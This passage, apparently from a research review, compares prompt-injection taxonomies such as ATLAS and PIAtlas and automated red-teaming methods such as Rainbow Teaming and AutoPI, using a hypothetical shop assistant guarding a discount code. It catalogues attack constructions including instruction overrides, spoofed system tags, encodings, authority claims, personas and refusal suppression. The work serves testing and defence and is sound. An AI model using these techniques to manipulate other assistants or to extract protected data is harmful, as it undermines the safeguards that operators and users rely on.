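The ATLAS entry for LLM Prompt Injection defines the attack and describes what an attacker gains, such as a foothold in the system, a way past the model's defences or the ability to issue privileged commands. Its three sub-techniques are Direct, Indirect and Triggered. In a Triggered injection, a user action or system event sets off the injection.

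The entry gives a generator a description of the attack, the places the text could go and what an attacker might want, but no guidance on how to write the text. All three sub-techniques concern delivery, and the entry has no examples or list of methods. These would fit in the neighbouring entry, LLM Prompt Crafting, but its description is only two sentences about designing prompts that bypass defences and revising them until they work.

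Three customers try to get the discount code from the shop's assistant. One claims to be the manager, another asks for the code as part of a story, and a third hides the request in an encoding. ATLAS classifies all three messages as AML.T0051.000, Direct. If the first customer puts the same authority claim in a product review, it becomes AML.T0051.001, Indirect, although the construction hasn't changed. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks by construction and found 631 different combinations of techniques. Nearly all of these templates are prompt injections, for which ATLAS has only three sub-techniques.

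The entry for LLM Jailbreak is more useful. Its description includes nine common strategies, each with a line of explanation:

- overriding earlier instructions
- giving the model a role or persona
- using fiction or hypotheticals
- asking for analysis or examples that happen to contain the forbidden content
- escalating over several turns
- demanding a strict output format
- disguising the request by encoding, translation or euphemism
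- presenting compliance as necessary for the main task
- adding an affirmative word to the end of the prompt

A generator could work from these nine strategies, but they are only bullet points in a description, with no identifiers or maturity levels, so a program that builds seeds from the names of ATLAS entries will miss them. The list also omits text that imitates the system's own formatting, though Damianakis and Psounis find a category for that elsewhere in ATLAS. The entry is even broader than the one for prompt injection, because it also covers attackers who remove a model's refusals by retraining it or editing its weights, which involves no adversarial prompt.

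New releases don't necessarily help. Version 5.0.0 added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, mostly about AI agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory or stealing credentials from its configuration. Only one of the 15, Triggered, was a form of prompt injection, and it concerns when the injection takes effect.

ATLAS suits its main purpose of following an intrusion from one stage to the next. An analyst at the shop could use separate ATLAS entries to record that someone crafted a prompt, injected it, extracted the system prompt and caused financial harm. A generator, though, needs variety within a single step, and ATLAS has little of it.

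### NIST and OWASP

According to Damianakis and Psounis, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attacks by both the attacker's objective and the attacker's capabilities. For the shop, this means asking what the customer wants and what access the customer has. The answers define the test, but they would again be the same for a claim of a technician's authority and an encoded request.

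Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of OWASP's list since 2023. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) has separate scenarios for direct, indirect and unintentional injection. In the unintentional scenario, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a language model. This is a real risk to an LLM application, but it involves no attacker whose method a generator could learn. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the 2026 edition organises its prompt-injection entry around delivery, how an injection spreads and encoding. Only encoding concerns how an injection is constructed.

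### PIAtlas: classification by construction

Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas in October 2026. This taxonomy classifies attacks only by their construction, not by their goal, their delivery or how the attacker found the wording.

PIAtlas is based on what an attacker could change in a text while keeping the request fixed. In its simplified account, a model makes six decisions about an instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises the instruction and ranks it against others, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the request in its situation, and chooses a form of response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and PIAtlas has one class for each part. A technique is one way of changing that part. The 34 techniques have 131 sub-techniques, which are recognisable forms that appear in public sources.

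| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Plain command, override, task embedding, emphasis, indirect phrasing, execution rules, proxy request |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Delimiters, control tokens, structured-data disguise, fabricated dialogue, counterfeit tool results |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to inspection | Character perturbation, encoding, language switching, fragmentation, overload, non-semantic sequence, rewording, surrogate syntax |
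| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Authority claim, emotional appeal, urgency and threat, pretext, commitment, social proof, argument and obligation |
| Scenario framing | The situation, meaning the world or role | Persona, simulation, fiction and hypotheticals, game or challenge |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Response priming, refusal suppression, forced format |

To make the same request for the discount code, a customer could ask outright (instruction manipulation), disguise the question as a notice from the shop's own software (structural spoofing) or encode it (obfuscation). The customer could also claim to be the manager (social engineering), make the request part of a game (scenario framing) or insist on an answer format that leaves no room for a refusal (output coercion).

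The labels apply to pieces of text, so one attack can have several. An annotator first decodes anything hidden, then tests for the other classes in a fixed order, with instruction manipulation last. Short rules cover the hard cases that recur. An authority claim is social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose and structural spoofing if it appears in a fake system tag. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but a person who claims a role is using social engineering. Arguing that the model shouldn't refuse is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

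The classes also correspond to different defences. Decoding text before checking it addresses obfuscation, for example, and separating instructions from data more clearly addresses structural spoofing. If the shop's assistant fails mainly on one class, the developer has some idea of what to repair.

PIAtlas can classify at least some new attacks without adding a class. Damianakis and Psounis count forged reasoning as fabricated dialogue. GPT-Red imitates its target's reasoning, which its developers believed was a new attack, but in PIAtlas it would therefore be a new form of a known technique. A seventh class would have to work through a part of the text that the existing six don't cover, and it couldn't be a technique within one of them. It would also need at least three independent public sources or incidents and its own kind of defence.

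Damianakis and Psounis stress that the six classes are a heuristic. The classes rest on current understanding of how models respond to text, and six is not a proven or final number. For instance, one could reasonably merge social engineering with scenario framing, though this would lose the distinction between giving a model a reason to comply and changing the situation presented to it.

Damianakis and Psounis checked PIAtlas for missing classes by comparing it with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. These contained 1,488 categories, of which 779 matched at least one class and 709 described something other than how an attack is constructed, such as its goal or delivery channel. None required a seventh class. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they did the matching themselves and a plain command that fails the tests for the other classes goes into instruction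 manipulation by default, so very little could be left over.

### The corpus and its labels

PICorpus, the collection that accompanies PIAtlas, contains 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and kept those with an MIT licence, which permits redistribution. They began with 868,374 records, and almost half were exact duplicates.

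The size of PICorpus is a poor measure of its variety. About 94% of the records come from public competitions and games in which people tried to trick a model. Some of those submissions aren't attacks, and in the two competitions with known results only about 2% achieved their objective. The benchmark material is also repetitive. The 2,000 templates from Agent Security Bench (ASB) combine just five wrappers with 400 tool names. PICorpus would need a lot of filtering before it could be used as a source of exemplars.

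Only 8,663 records have PIAtlas labels. These are the 4,663 benchmark templates and a random sample of 4,000 records from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with active defences. For each record, Claude Opus 5.5 received the list of techniques and returned every one it found, quoting the words that showed it. More than 99.5% of these quotations appear verbatim in the records.

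The first author then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels reached a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. (Micro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that matched the author's with the share of the author's labels that the model found.) Despite these high scores, only 56% of the records received exactly the same set of techniques from both. No second person labelled the sample, so the check shows that a model can apply the rules much as one of their creators does, but not that two independent testers would agree.

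Even so, labels like these make a proper test of anchoring possible. A similarity score would take less work, but it isn't good enough yet. Damianakis and Psounis used an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to group the benchmark templates without using their labels. When they instructed it to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic, the groups' agreement with the PIAtlas labels rose from 0.36 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But when they sorted the templates into ten groups, templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs, because each benchmark's writing style still hid how the templates were constructed.

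### What common benchmarks leave out

The labels also show which constructions a benchmark contains. The table gives the percentage of templates that contain each class for four agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences, for all the benchmarks together, and for the LLMail-Inject sample. A class counts as exercised if it appears in at least 5% of the templates.

| Source | Templates | Instruction | Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social | Scenario | Output | Classes exercised |
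|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

Each of the four agent benchmarks covers only two to four of the six classes, and none contains a scenario-framing template. Even four overstates the coverage, since AgentDojo and AgentDyn have only four obfuscation templates between them. A defence that does well on all four benchmarks has not been tested against personas or fictional settings, and has faced almost no attempts to constrain the response. A tester who uses these benchmarks as seed examples would pass the same gaps on to the generator.

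Most attacks combine a few methods. The median benchmark template uses two classes and three techniques, and 77% of templates use only one or two classes. Instruction manipulation appears in nearly every template, so covering it in a test achieves very little. Coverage of the other five classes is more informative.

The competition attacks use far more obfuscation and structural spoofing than the benchmark templates. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that people facing a live defence turn to the classes that benchmarks neglect. This is convincing for obfuscation but weaker for social engineering, because ASB makes up 43% of the benchmark templates and contains essentially no social engineering. Excluding ASB raises social engineering from 29% to about 52% of the benchmark templates, but obfuscation only from 5% to about 9%. Corrected for labelling errors, the competition shares are 59% for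 social engineering and 63% for obfuscation. These shares come from a single email competition, and the sample over-represents attacks that got the assistant to call its email tool.

### What a taxonomy needs to supply seeds

A taxonomy is a useful source of seeds if it classifies attacks along one axis, its categories overlap little, and its entries are concrete enough to write seed examples from.

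If a taxonomy sorts attacks only by the property the tester wants to vary, the generator has to change that property to produce an attack in a new category. A taxonomy that mixes attack goals with ways of constructing the prompt lets the generator use an authority claim for every goal and appear to have explored widely while using only one construction.

Overlapping categories make a test's coverage look broader than it is, because one successful attack can count in several of them. Suppose an attacker extracts a system prompt by claiming to be the shop's manager. In ATLAS, that one message could count under four entries: LLM Prompt Crafting, Direct prompt injection, Extract LLM System Prompt and LLM Data Leakage. In PIAtlas, it would count as social engineering and probably instruction manipulation. An attack that combines many methods can count in several PIAtlas classes. To address this,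 a tester could also try each class on its own, except instruction manipulation, which is almost always present.

Concreteness matters because a generator will fill in whatever a description leaves out. Given only "LLM Prompt Injection", it will probably write the most familiar kind of injection. "Counterfeit tool results" with a one-sentence definition leaves it much less to fill in.

| Property | ATLAS | PIAtlas |
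|---|---|---|
| One axis | Poor. Entries on prompts mix purpose, delivery, disguise and the number of turns | Good. Construction only |
| Little overlap | Poor. One message can fall under several entries | Good for classes and fair for techniques, though only one person has checked the labels |
| Concrete units | Poor, apart from the nine jailbreak strategies | Good. Each technique has a definition, known forms and a worked example |

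PIAtlas is the better source of technique descriptions, and one generator, AutoPI, already searches it for attacks. Its categories have not yet been shown to make testing more effective. Damianakis and Psounis present class-by-class search as a consequence of their design and say it still needs a controlled comparison with unguided search.

ATLAS has better evidence than PIAtlas about which attacks matter. Its maturity levels distinguish laboratory results from attacks that criminals have carried out, and its case studies show how attacks unfold in real products. PIAtlas has no maturity levels. How often a class appears in PICorpus reflects what people chose to publish, not how dangerous the class is, and a construction that works on one model may fail on another.

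ATLAS also covers the system around the model, including an agent's tools, memory and stored credentials. These can matter more than an attack's wording. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed attacks from 2024 to 2026 and found that none needed more than three classes. Many depended mainly on how the attack was delivered, such as in a web page comment hidden from people but readable by the model. A tester who tried all 34 techniques only in the shop's chat window would miss any weakness in how the assistant handles product reviews.

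The two taxonomies can therefore supply different parts of a test. The shop's tester could take the goal (extracting the system prompt) and two delivery methods (direct and indirect) from ATLAS, and the 34 techniques from PIAtlas. That makes 68 combinations if each test uses one technique, which is few enough to try them all.

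## Generating attacks category by category from a taxonomy

Once a tester has a list of techniques, a program can work through it and set the category for each attack the generator writes, so the category no longer depends on what the generator's examples have in common. The program also records which categories have produced a successful attack. However, many attempts go to techniques that the target resists.

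### Rainbow Teaming's grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to jailbreaks. Its grid has ten risk categories on one side, such as fraud and criminal planning, and ten attack styles on the other, such as role play, misspellings and authority manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for that combination. The design comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall.

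Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from anywhere in the grid.
2. It picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
3. The generator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style. The program drops the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
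5. The judge compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. Whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer keeps the place.

A shop could use attack goals specific to its business as the rows (obtaining the discount code, another customer's address or an unauthorised refund) and attack constructions as the columns. A prompt that claimed authority and almost obtained the code might then become the parent of an encoded request for the address.

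Samvelyan and colleagues used comparisons instead of scores for two reasons. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, the program can't recognise a better one.

Choosing the cell first pushes the generator into categories it might otherwise cover poorly, and the program does not have to classify each result. But the attack-style label then records only the requested style. A prompt in the misspellings column may succeed for a reason other than its misspellings.

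Rainbow Teaming also depends on examples. The generator produced the first prompts without a seed dataset, but the rewriting step uses few-shot prompts, with a separate set of human-written examples for each attack style. The set used at each step depends on the attack style selected from the grid, so no single set can influence every prompt in the run.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and from Llama 3 8B. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, it was 98%. These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The percentages are closer to a measure of coverage than to an ordinary attack success rate, because each cell contributes only one prompt and the search had an average of 20 rounds per cell to find it.

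Two reduced versions did worse against Llama 2. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Moving a prompt from one category to another therefore seems to help. Small random edits may rarely turn one construction into another, but a generator can do this when told which category to target.

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) added a memory to the grid. When the generator rewrites a prompt for a cell's attack style, it is given the last three prompts that won that cell, each with another model's critique of how well it worked. Against the same Llama 2 model, 74% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 54% in the paper's own run of Rainbow Teaming. More than half of the gain came from two of the eleven risk categories, specialised advice and privacy. Successes were also spread more evenly across risk categories, with an evenness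 index of 0.95 compared with 0.89, but the index does not measure their spread across attack styles.

After 1,000 rounds, ASR was 62% with two remembered prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. Chance may account for much of these differences, since ASR did not rise or fall steadily with memory size. Toh and colleagues could not precisely reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results. They attribute this to their generator, which had 7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

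They also used the finished grid as a seed set. GPT-4 wrote variations on its 81 successful prompts, and 61% of the 271 new prompts succeeded. This is an easy way to get more attacks, though the variations will mostly have the same structure as the originals.

### A conflicting measurement

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, report something quite different. OpenRT is a testing framework that contains 37 attack methods, including its own implementation of Rainbow Teaming. To measure diversity, they convert the successful prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and average the distance between every pair:

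$$\text{Diversity}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of successful prompts and *eᵢ* is the embedding of prompt *i*. Against GPT-5.2, the most varied method scored 0.820 and Rainbow Teaming scored less than 0.001. Rainbow Teaming was designed to produce varied prompts, but Wang and colleagues conclude that it generates virtually identical ones for different requests.

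The most likely explanation is a lack of data. Rainbow Teaming had an ASR of 0.5% against GPT-5.2. All the success rates in OpenRT's tables are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test requests, so 0.5% would be a single success. With one successful prompt there are no pairs to compare, and the formula divides by zero, which a program might well record as zero diversity.

This doesn't explain everything. HADES, an attack that uses images, scored 0.604 for diversity with an ASR of 0%, so Wang and colleagues can't have computed every score from successful prompts in the same test. Two other image attacks also scored below 0.001, one of them with an ASR of 65%. Those two may score low because they keep the text fixed and vary the picture, but Rainbow Teaming uses only text. A fault in the implementation may also explain the low scores.

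The diversity score is therefore weak evidence against the original method, and the success rates are more informative. OpenRT's version of Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 73.5% of requests against Gemini 3 Pro and 96.5% against Hunyuan-A13B, but on only 3.5% against GPT-5.1 and 0.5% against GPT-5.2. High success rates on 2024 models don't carry over to every newer model, at least with this implementation and generator.

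### Coverage and the weakest class

Embedding distance measures how different two texts are, but not whether they attack in different ways. Coverage needs a taxonomy. If *U* is the set of categories at one level of the taxonomy, then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}s_u$$

where *sᵤ* is 1 if at least one successful attack belongs to category *u*, and 0 otherwise. An attack can belong to several categories. If the shop's tester obtains the discount code with authority claims and encodings but with none of the other 32 PIAtlas techniques, coverage is 2/34, or about 6%, however many times those two succeed.

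Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, explain why this matters for judging how safe a target is. Let *R_c*(*f*) be the share of scenarios in which target *f* holds out against the best attacker who uses only class *c*. A target is only as strong as its weakest class. A test that includes a subset *S* of all classes *C* can find the weakest class in *S*, and

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c(f)\ \ge\ \min_{c\in C}R_c(f)$$

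The two sides are equal if *S* includes the weakest class. Otherwise the test overstates robustness. Suppose the shop's assistant protects its code in 95% of conversations against plain instructions, 90% against structural spoofing, 80% against social engineering and 40% against scenario framing. A test without scenario framing would put its robustness at 80% instead of 40%. The four common agent benchmarks contain no scenario framing, so this omission is realistic.

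More attempts don't necessarily fill such a gap. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and could use any method. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model resisted attack in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used turn injection, but evidently didn't use it enough.

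Coverage is a crude proxy for this worst case because it counts a technique that worked once in a thousand scenarios the same as one that worked in half of them. A tester also needs the success rate for each class, and Damianakis and Psounis recommend reporting both.

ASR and coverage can point in opposite directions. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a Google system that searches for prompt injections in AI agents. They count distinct combinations of consequence, injection method and place where the text enters. One component of ASPIRE looks for new combinations, and another works on those that already look promising. They also ran each component alone:

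| Components used | Combinations found | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search for new combinations | 81 | 40.0% |
| Work on promising ones | 24 | 45.5% |
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |

The second component would look better than the first by success rate alone, but it found fewer than a third as many weaknesses. The 96 combinations represent fewer than 96 ways of writing an attack, because one injection method that leads to ten consequences counts ten times.

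The two measures can also rank defences differently. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis note that MELON removed more of the distinct combinations than PI-Guard did (18.8% compared with 12.5%). Neither defence reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

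### How AutoPI searches PIAtlas

A generator may not use every technique named in its prompt. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) gave a generator seven jailbreak techniques and had it reason about which to use as a conversation developed. With ten attempts per goal, it achieved 97% of the goals against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo. But a generator that chooses its own techniques can get such results by repeatedly using only two or three of them.

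Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to automatically search their taxonomy, PIAtlas, for indirect prompt injections. A benchmark supplies the attack goal and the place for the injected text, so AutoPI varies only how that text is constructed. It needs no training and no access to the target's weights or system prompt. After each attempt, it receives the success or failure of the attack and the target's tool calls and visible replies.

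The search has three phases, and a tester can leave out or reorder any of them.

The first phase tries a fixed attack, if the tester has one. Damianakis and Psounis call this attack the seed. For AgentDojo, they used the benchmark's own template, which presents the attacker's request as an important note that the agent should deal with before its task.

The second phase works through the taxonomy, making one attempt for each of 132 sub-techniques. The published list has 131, and AutoPI adds an entry for a technique that had none. The generator receives the sub-technique's name and definition, the parent technique's definition and one example. It then writes a short line that uses the sub-technique and states the goal. AutoPI starts with the sub-techniques that Damianakis and Psounis thought most promising.

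In the third phase, AutoPI returns to the failures. A judge reads what the target did and picks a reason from a fixed list, such as that the target ignored the text as data or found it out of place. It adds one sentence of explanation but doesn't suggest a repair. The generator then writes a different variant with the same construction, using the judge's comments and a list of recent failed rewrites. In the full version, each failed line from the sweep gets three such variants, which makes

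$$1+132\times(1+3)=529$$

attempts per scenario at most. The search normally stops at the first success.

For the shop, the benchmark would set the goal (the discount code) and the location (a product review). The sweep would try a review that resembles an error notice, then one that resembles a tool result, and so on through the list. If the assistant treated the error notice as part of the review and ignored it, the judge would record this, and the generator would try another kind of notice.

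The generator mostly produces the kind of attack the program specifies. Damianakis and Psounis had three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label the successful attacks from the text alone, without seeing the intended sub-technique. Of the 132 scenarios that the sweep phase broke and the labellers could classify, 73% had an attack that used the intended sub-technique, 78% the intended technique and 85% the intended class. Some of the mismatches are probably labelling errors. The figures cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how closely the failed attempts followed their descriptions.

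Few lines in the sweep (about 3%) also copied the taxonomy's example verbatim with a new goal inserted. Others may have borrowed from the example more loosely. Nobody has run the sweep with definitions alone to see what the examples contribute.

### A strong seed against a full sweep

The most useful experiment for choosing seeds compares two methods, each given 529 attempts per scenario. One repeatedly rewrites AgentDojo's template, and the other runs the full sweep with refinement. The benchmark has 949 scenarios, and Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, served as target, generator and judge.

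| | Rewriting the template | Full sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques with a success (of 34) | 20 | 31 |
| Techniques after 100 attempts | 20 | 24 |

Both strategies broke far more scenarios than the unmodified template, which broke 10.4%. Rewriting the template broke many more than the other strategy, but it stopped producing new techniques after 100 attempts. About 99% of its successful attacks kept at least one technique from the original. This is the best measurement so far of how strongly an example limits a generator to the example's method, although an attack that kept one of the template's techniques could also add others.

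The sweep's lower ASR is not surprising. The sweep tries each sub-technique four times, and 54 of the 132 never succeeded. The other strategy makes over 500 attempts with the benchmark's own template, which was written for these scenarios. Because the search stops at the first success, some of the 54 might have worked if they had come earlier in the order.

The sweep found attacks in areas that the others hardly covered. It had 16 successes with scenario framing, across all four techniques in that class. In one attack, the attacker asked for a script in which the assistant carries out the request. The sweep's lines were also short, with a median of 31 words.

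A tester with enough resources may be able to use both strategies. Together they broke 70.6% of the scenarios (with up to 601 attempts for the template), only slightly more than rewriting the template alone. The sweep added variety but broke few additional scenarios on this target.

### When the seed is weak

AgentDojo's template was made for that benchmark, an advantage most testers' exemplars lack. Damianakis and Psounis also tried it, unchanged, on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios in which agents use tools, write code or operate a computer, and it broke none of them. With 529 attempts, rewriting the template broke 12 scenarios and the full sweep broke 14. The successes from rewriting covered three of the six classes, and those from the sweep covered four.

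A difference of two scenarios could easily be due to chance. The sweep was also at a disadvantage because the generator declined some of the goals and produced no usable line for 24% of the sweep's attempts. Even so, the template did not give the large lead here that it gave on AgentDojo. For a tester with a new kind of application and no proven exemplar, technique descriptions look at least as good a starting point.

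The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model that resists injection much better, are even harder to interpret. The template alone broke 4 of 97 scenarios. Rewriting the template broke 6, as did the full sweep, and two rival attackers broke 5 each. Damianakis and Psounis describe the sweep's advantage over its rivals as 20% to 50% in ASR and 25% to 400% in class coverage. The ASR percentages come from differences of one or two scenarios, and the coverage percentages come from comparing the sweep's five classes with its rivals' four, two and one. On a target this robust, hundreds of attempts per scenario produce too few successes to rank the methods.

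### Trained attackers and costs

The three rival methods differ in how they prepare for the test. *Climbing the Hill*, or CtH, trains a generator by reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust targets. PIMiner assembles a library of strategies before the test and then uses it. AutoDojo has a language model improve its attacks during the test, with no training beforehand.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B. For the ASR figures, most attackers had about the same total compute, but AutoDojo used roughly three times that amount, rewriting the template used three quarters of it, and the sweep without refinement used less than a third. AutoDojo doesn't support the workspace suite, which is the hardest and contains 560 of the 949 scenarios, so a separate column excludes that suite. The rivals' coverage figures come from longer runs.

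| Attacker | ASR, all scenarios | ASR without workspace | Techniques (of 34) | GPU-seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | at least 4.7 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 14.5 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, sweep without refinement | 24.4% | 50.8% | 26 | 0.6 |
| AutoDojo | not run | 62.2% | 21 | 2.9 |

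CtH has a far higher attack success rate. It broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, about as many as the full sweep broke in 529 attempts. But it used a narrow range of methods. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority, and in 95% it argued that the target had an obligation to comply. OpenAI's GPT-Red also converged on a narrow class of attacks in early runs against a single target.

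Damianakis and Psounis built PIMiner's library from AgentDojo scenarios with the same Qwen model, so the test reused both the benchmark and the target. The comparison on IPI Arena partly corrects for this. PIMiner broke 16 of the 41 scenarios there, CtH 15 and the full sweep 14. On the 21 scenarios not used to build PIMiner's library, PIMiner broke 9, CtH 8 and the full sweep 10.

AutoPI uses little compute per attempt because its generator writes one short line each time, while PIMiner's writes around ten thousand tokens. For a tester, though, compute per successful attack is the more useful measure. With the same total compute, CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, so it used about half as much for each one. That includes a share of CtH's training, which Damianakis and Psounis estimate at 78 GPU-hours in total and spread over its attempts on both benchmarks. The true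 training cost is probably higher, because the released version of CtH was trained against commercial models at an unreported cost.

The sweep is more economical for a tester who needs variety or often faces new targets. Without refinement, it took about 29 GPU-hours to cover all of AgentDojo and found successful attacks with 26 techniques, more than any rival. When a new edition of the taxonomy adds categories, the sweep can include them without code changes, whereas a trained attacker may need more training.

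### Is the coverage result circular?

AutoPI generates attacks from PIAtlas categories and is then scored on how many of those categories it covers. A system designed this way will naturally cover more of them, so the count of 31 techniques may reflect the scoring method more than the attacks.

The labelling method removes the crudest version of this problem because it credits each attack for what its text contains, regardless of what AutoPI was meant to produce. The same procedure applies to attacks from rival methods. Damianakis and Psounis made two further checks.

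The first uses 98 successes from each attacker, because coverage tends to rise with the number of successes. The full sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and CtH 16.5. The sweep still leads, but by much less than 31 to 22. The lead grew to 26.0 against 20.8 for PIMiner when the comparison used 132 successes from each attacker and excluded every scenario that the template could break on its own.

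The order reverses with very small samples. In samples of eight successes on AgentDojo, PIMiner covers 14.3 techniques and the full sweep covers 10.1. A typical PIMiner attack combines several constructions, while AutoPI requests one at a time, so a few PIMiner attacks can fill many categories. Whether combining constructions is as useful as using them separately depends on the purpose, but separate attacks make it easier to tell which construction worked.

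The second check measures how varied the attacks are without using the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis replaced the goals with placeholders, embedded the attacks and measured the average distance between them. They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct texts in a sample. With their preferred encoder, the full sweep and PIMiner tied on the Vendi score at 9.7, and the sweep led slightly on average distance, 0.47 to 0.45. With a second encoder, PIMiner led on both. The sweep led on both measures with both encoders only when the scenarios that the template breaks were excluded.

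These checks support a weaker claim than the headline one. AutoPI's attacks are at least about as varied as PIMiner's and more varied than CtH's, and its advantage is clearest on scenarios where the standard template fails. But the embedding check is not very strong evidence, because tests on PICorpus had already shown that embeddings are poor at recognising how an attack is constructed. Labelling all the attacks with an independent taxonomy would give better evidence. AutoPI can read other taxonomies, but Damianakis and Psounis haven't run it with one.

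### Does variety help the defender?

The main argument for coverage is that varied attacks make better training data. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a target on AutoPI's attacks, so their experiments can't confirm this. They cite other research as support, in particular a study of ReTA, a method for training models to resist prompt injection.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, began with a pilot experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained it on ordinary benchmark attacks plus attacks from RL-Hammer, a generator trained with reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. After training, the model was slightly more vulnerable to one unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

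Damianakis and Psounis cite that result, but across all the unseen fixed attacks, average ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and against a search that adapted to the target, it fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Training on a narrow set helped overall, despite a setback on one family. The pilot had no comparison group trained on the same number of more varied attacks, so we can't tell how much the narrowness limited the improvement.

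A second experiment by He, Wang and colleagues comes closer. They gave RL-Hammer an extra reward for attacks that earlier strategies did not explain well. A language model first describes the strategy of each attack in words. The system turns these descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix *X*, and looks for a small dictionary *V* of basic strategies that can rebuild them:

$$\min_{V,A}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-VA\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert A\rVert_{1}$$

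The matrix *A* gives the amount of each basic strategy in each attack, and the second term keeps most of its entries at zero. For a new attack, a judge rates how well the closest basic strategies explain it, and the reward rises as the rating falls. This is another way to push a generator into new categories, but the categories come from the attacks themselves rather than a published taxonomy.

They split each run into phases of 50 steps, trained a fresh copy of the model on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on a family of attacks it had not seen. Between the first and last phases, ASR on the unseen family rose from 20% to 25% without the extra reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend favours variety, and the later attacks moved further from known strategies. But the run with the reward started much worse and only reached the other run's starting level. With one small model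 and one test family, a final difference of five percentage points is suggestive at most.

None of six adaptive attacks exceeded 10% ASR against the finished ReTA defence on either of two models, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75%. Besides using varied attacks, ReTA trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. In the pilot, adding this kind of reasoning to the training lowered average ASR on unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.19% without changing the variety of attacks, so most of the protection may come from the reasoning.

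Evidence from jailbreaks is somewhat more direct. According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) found that covering more attack skills in a training set of the same size improves resistance to unseen jailbreaks. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming's prompts made models more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of Rainbow Teaming. For prompt injection, the missing experiment is to train one copy of a target on attacks from AutoPI and another on the same number of attacks from a narrower attacker such as CtH, then test both on attacks from neither source.

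## Building a seed set by hand

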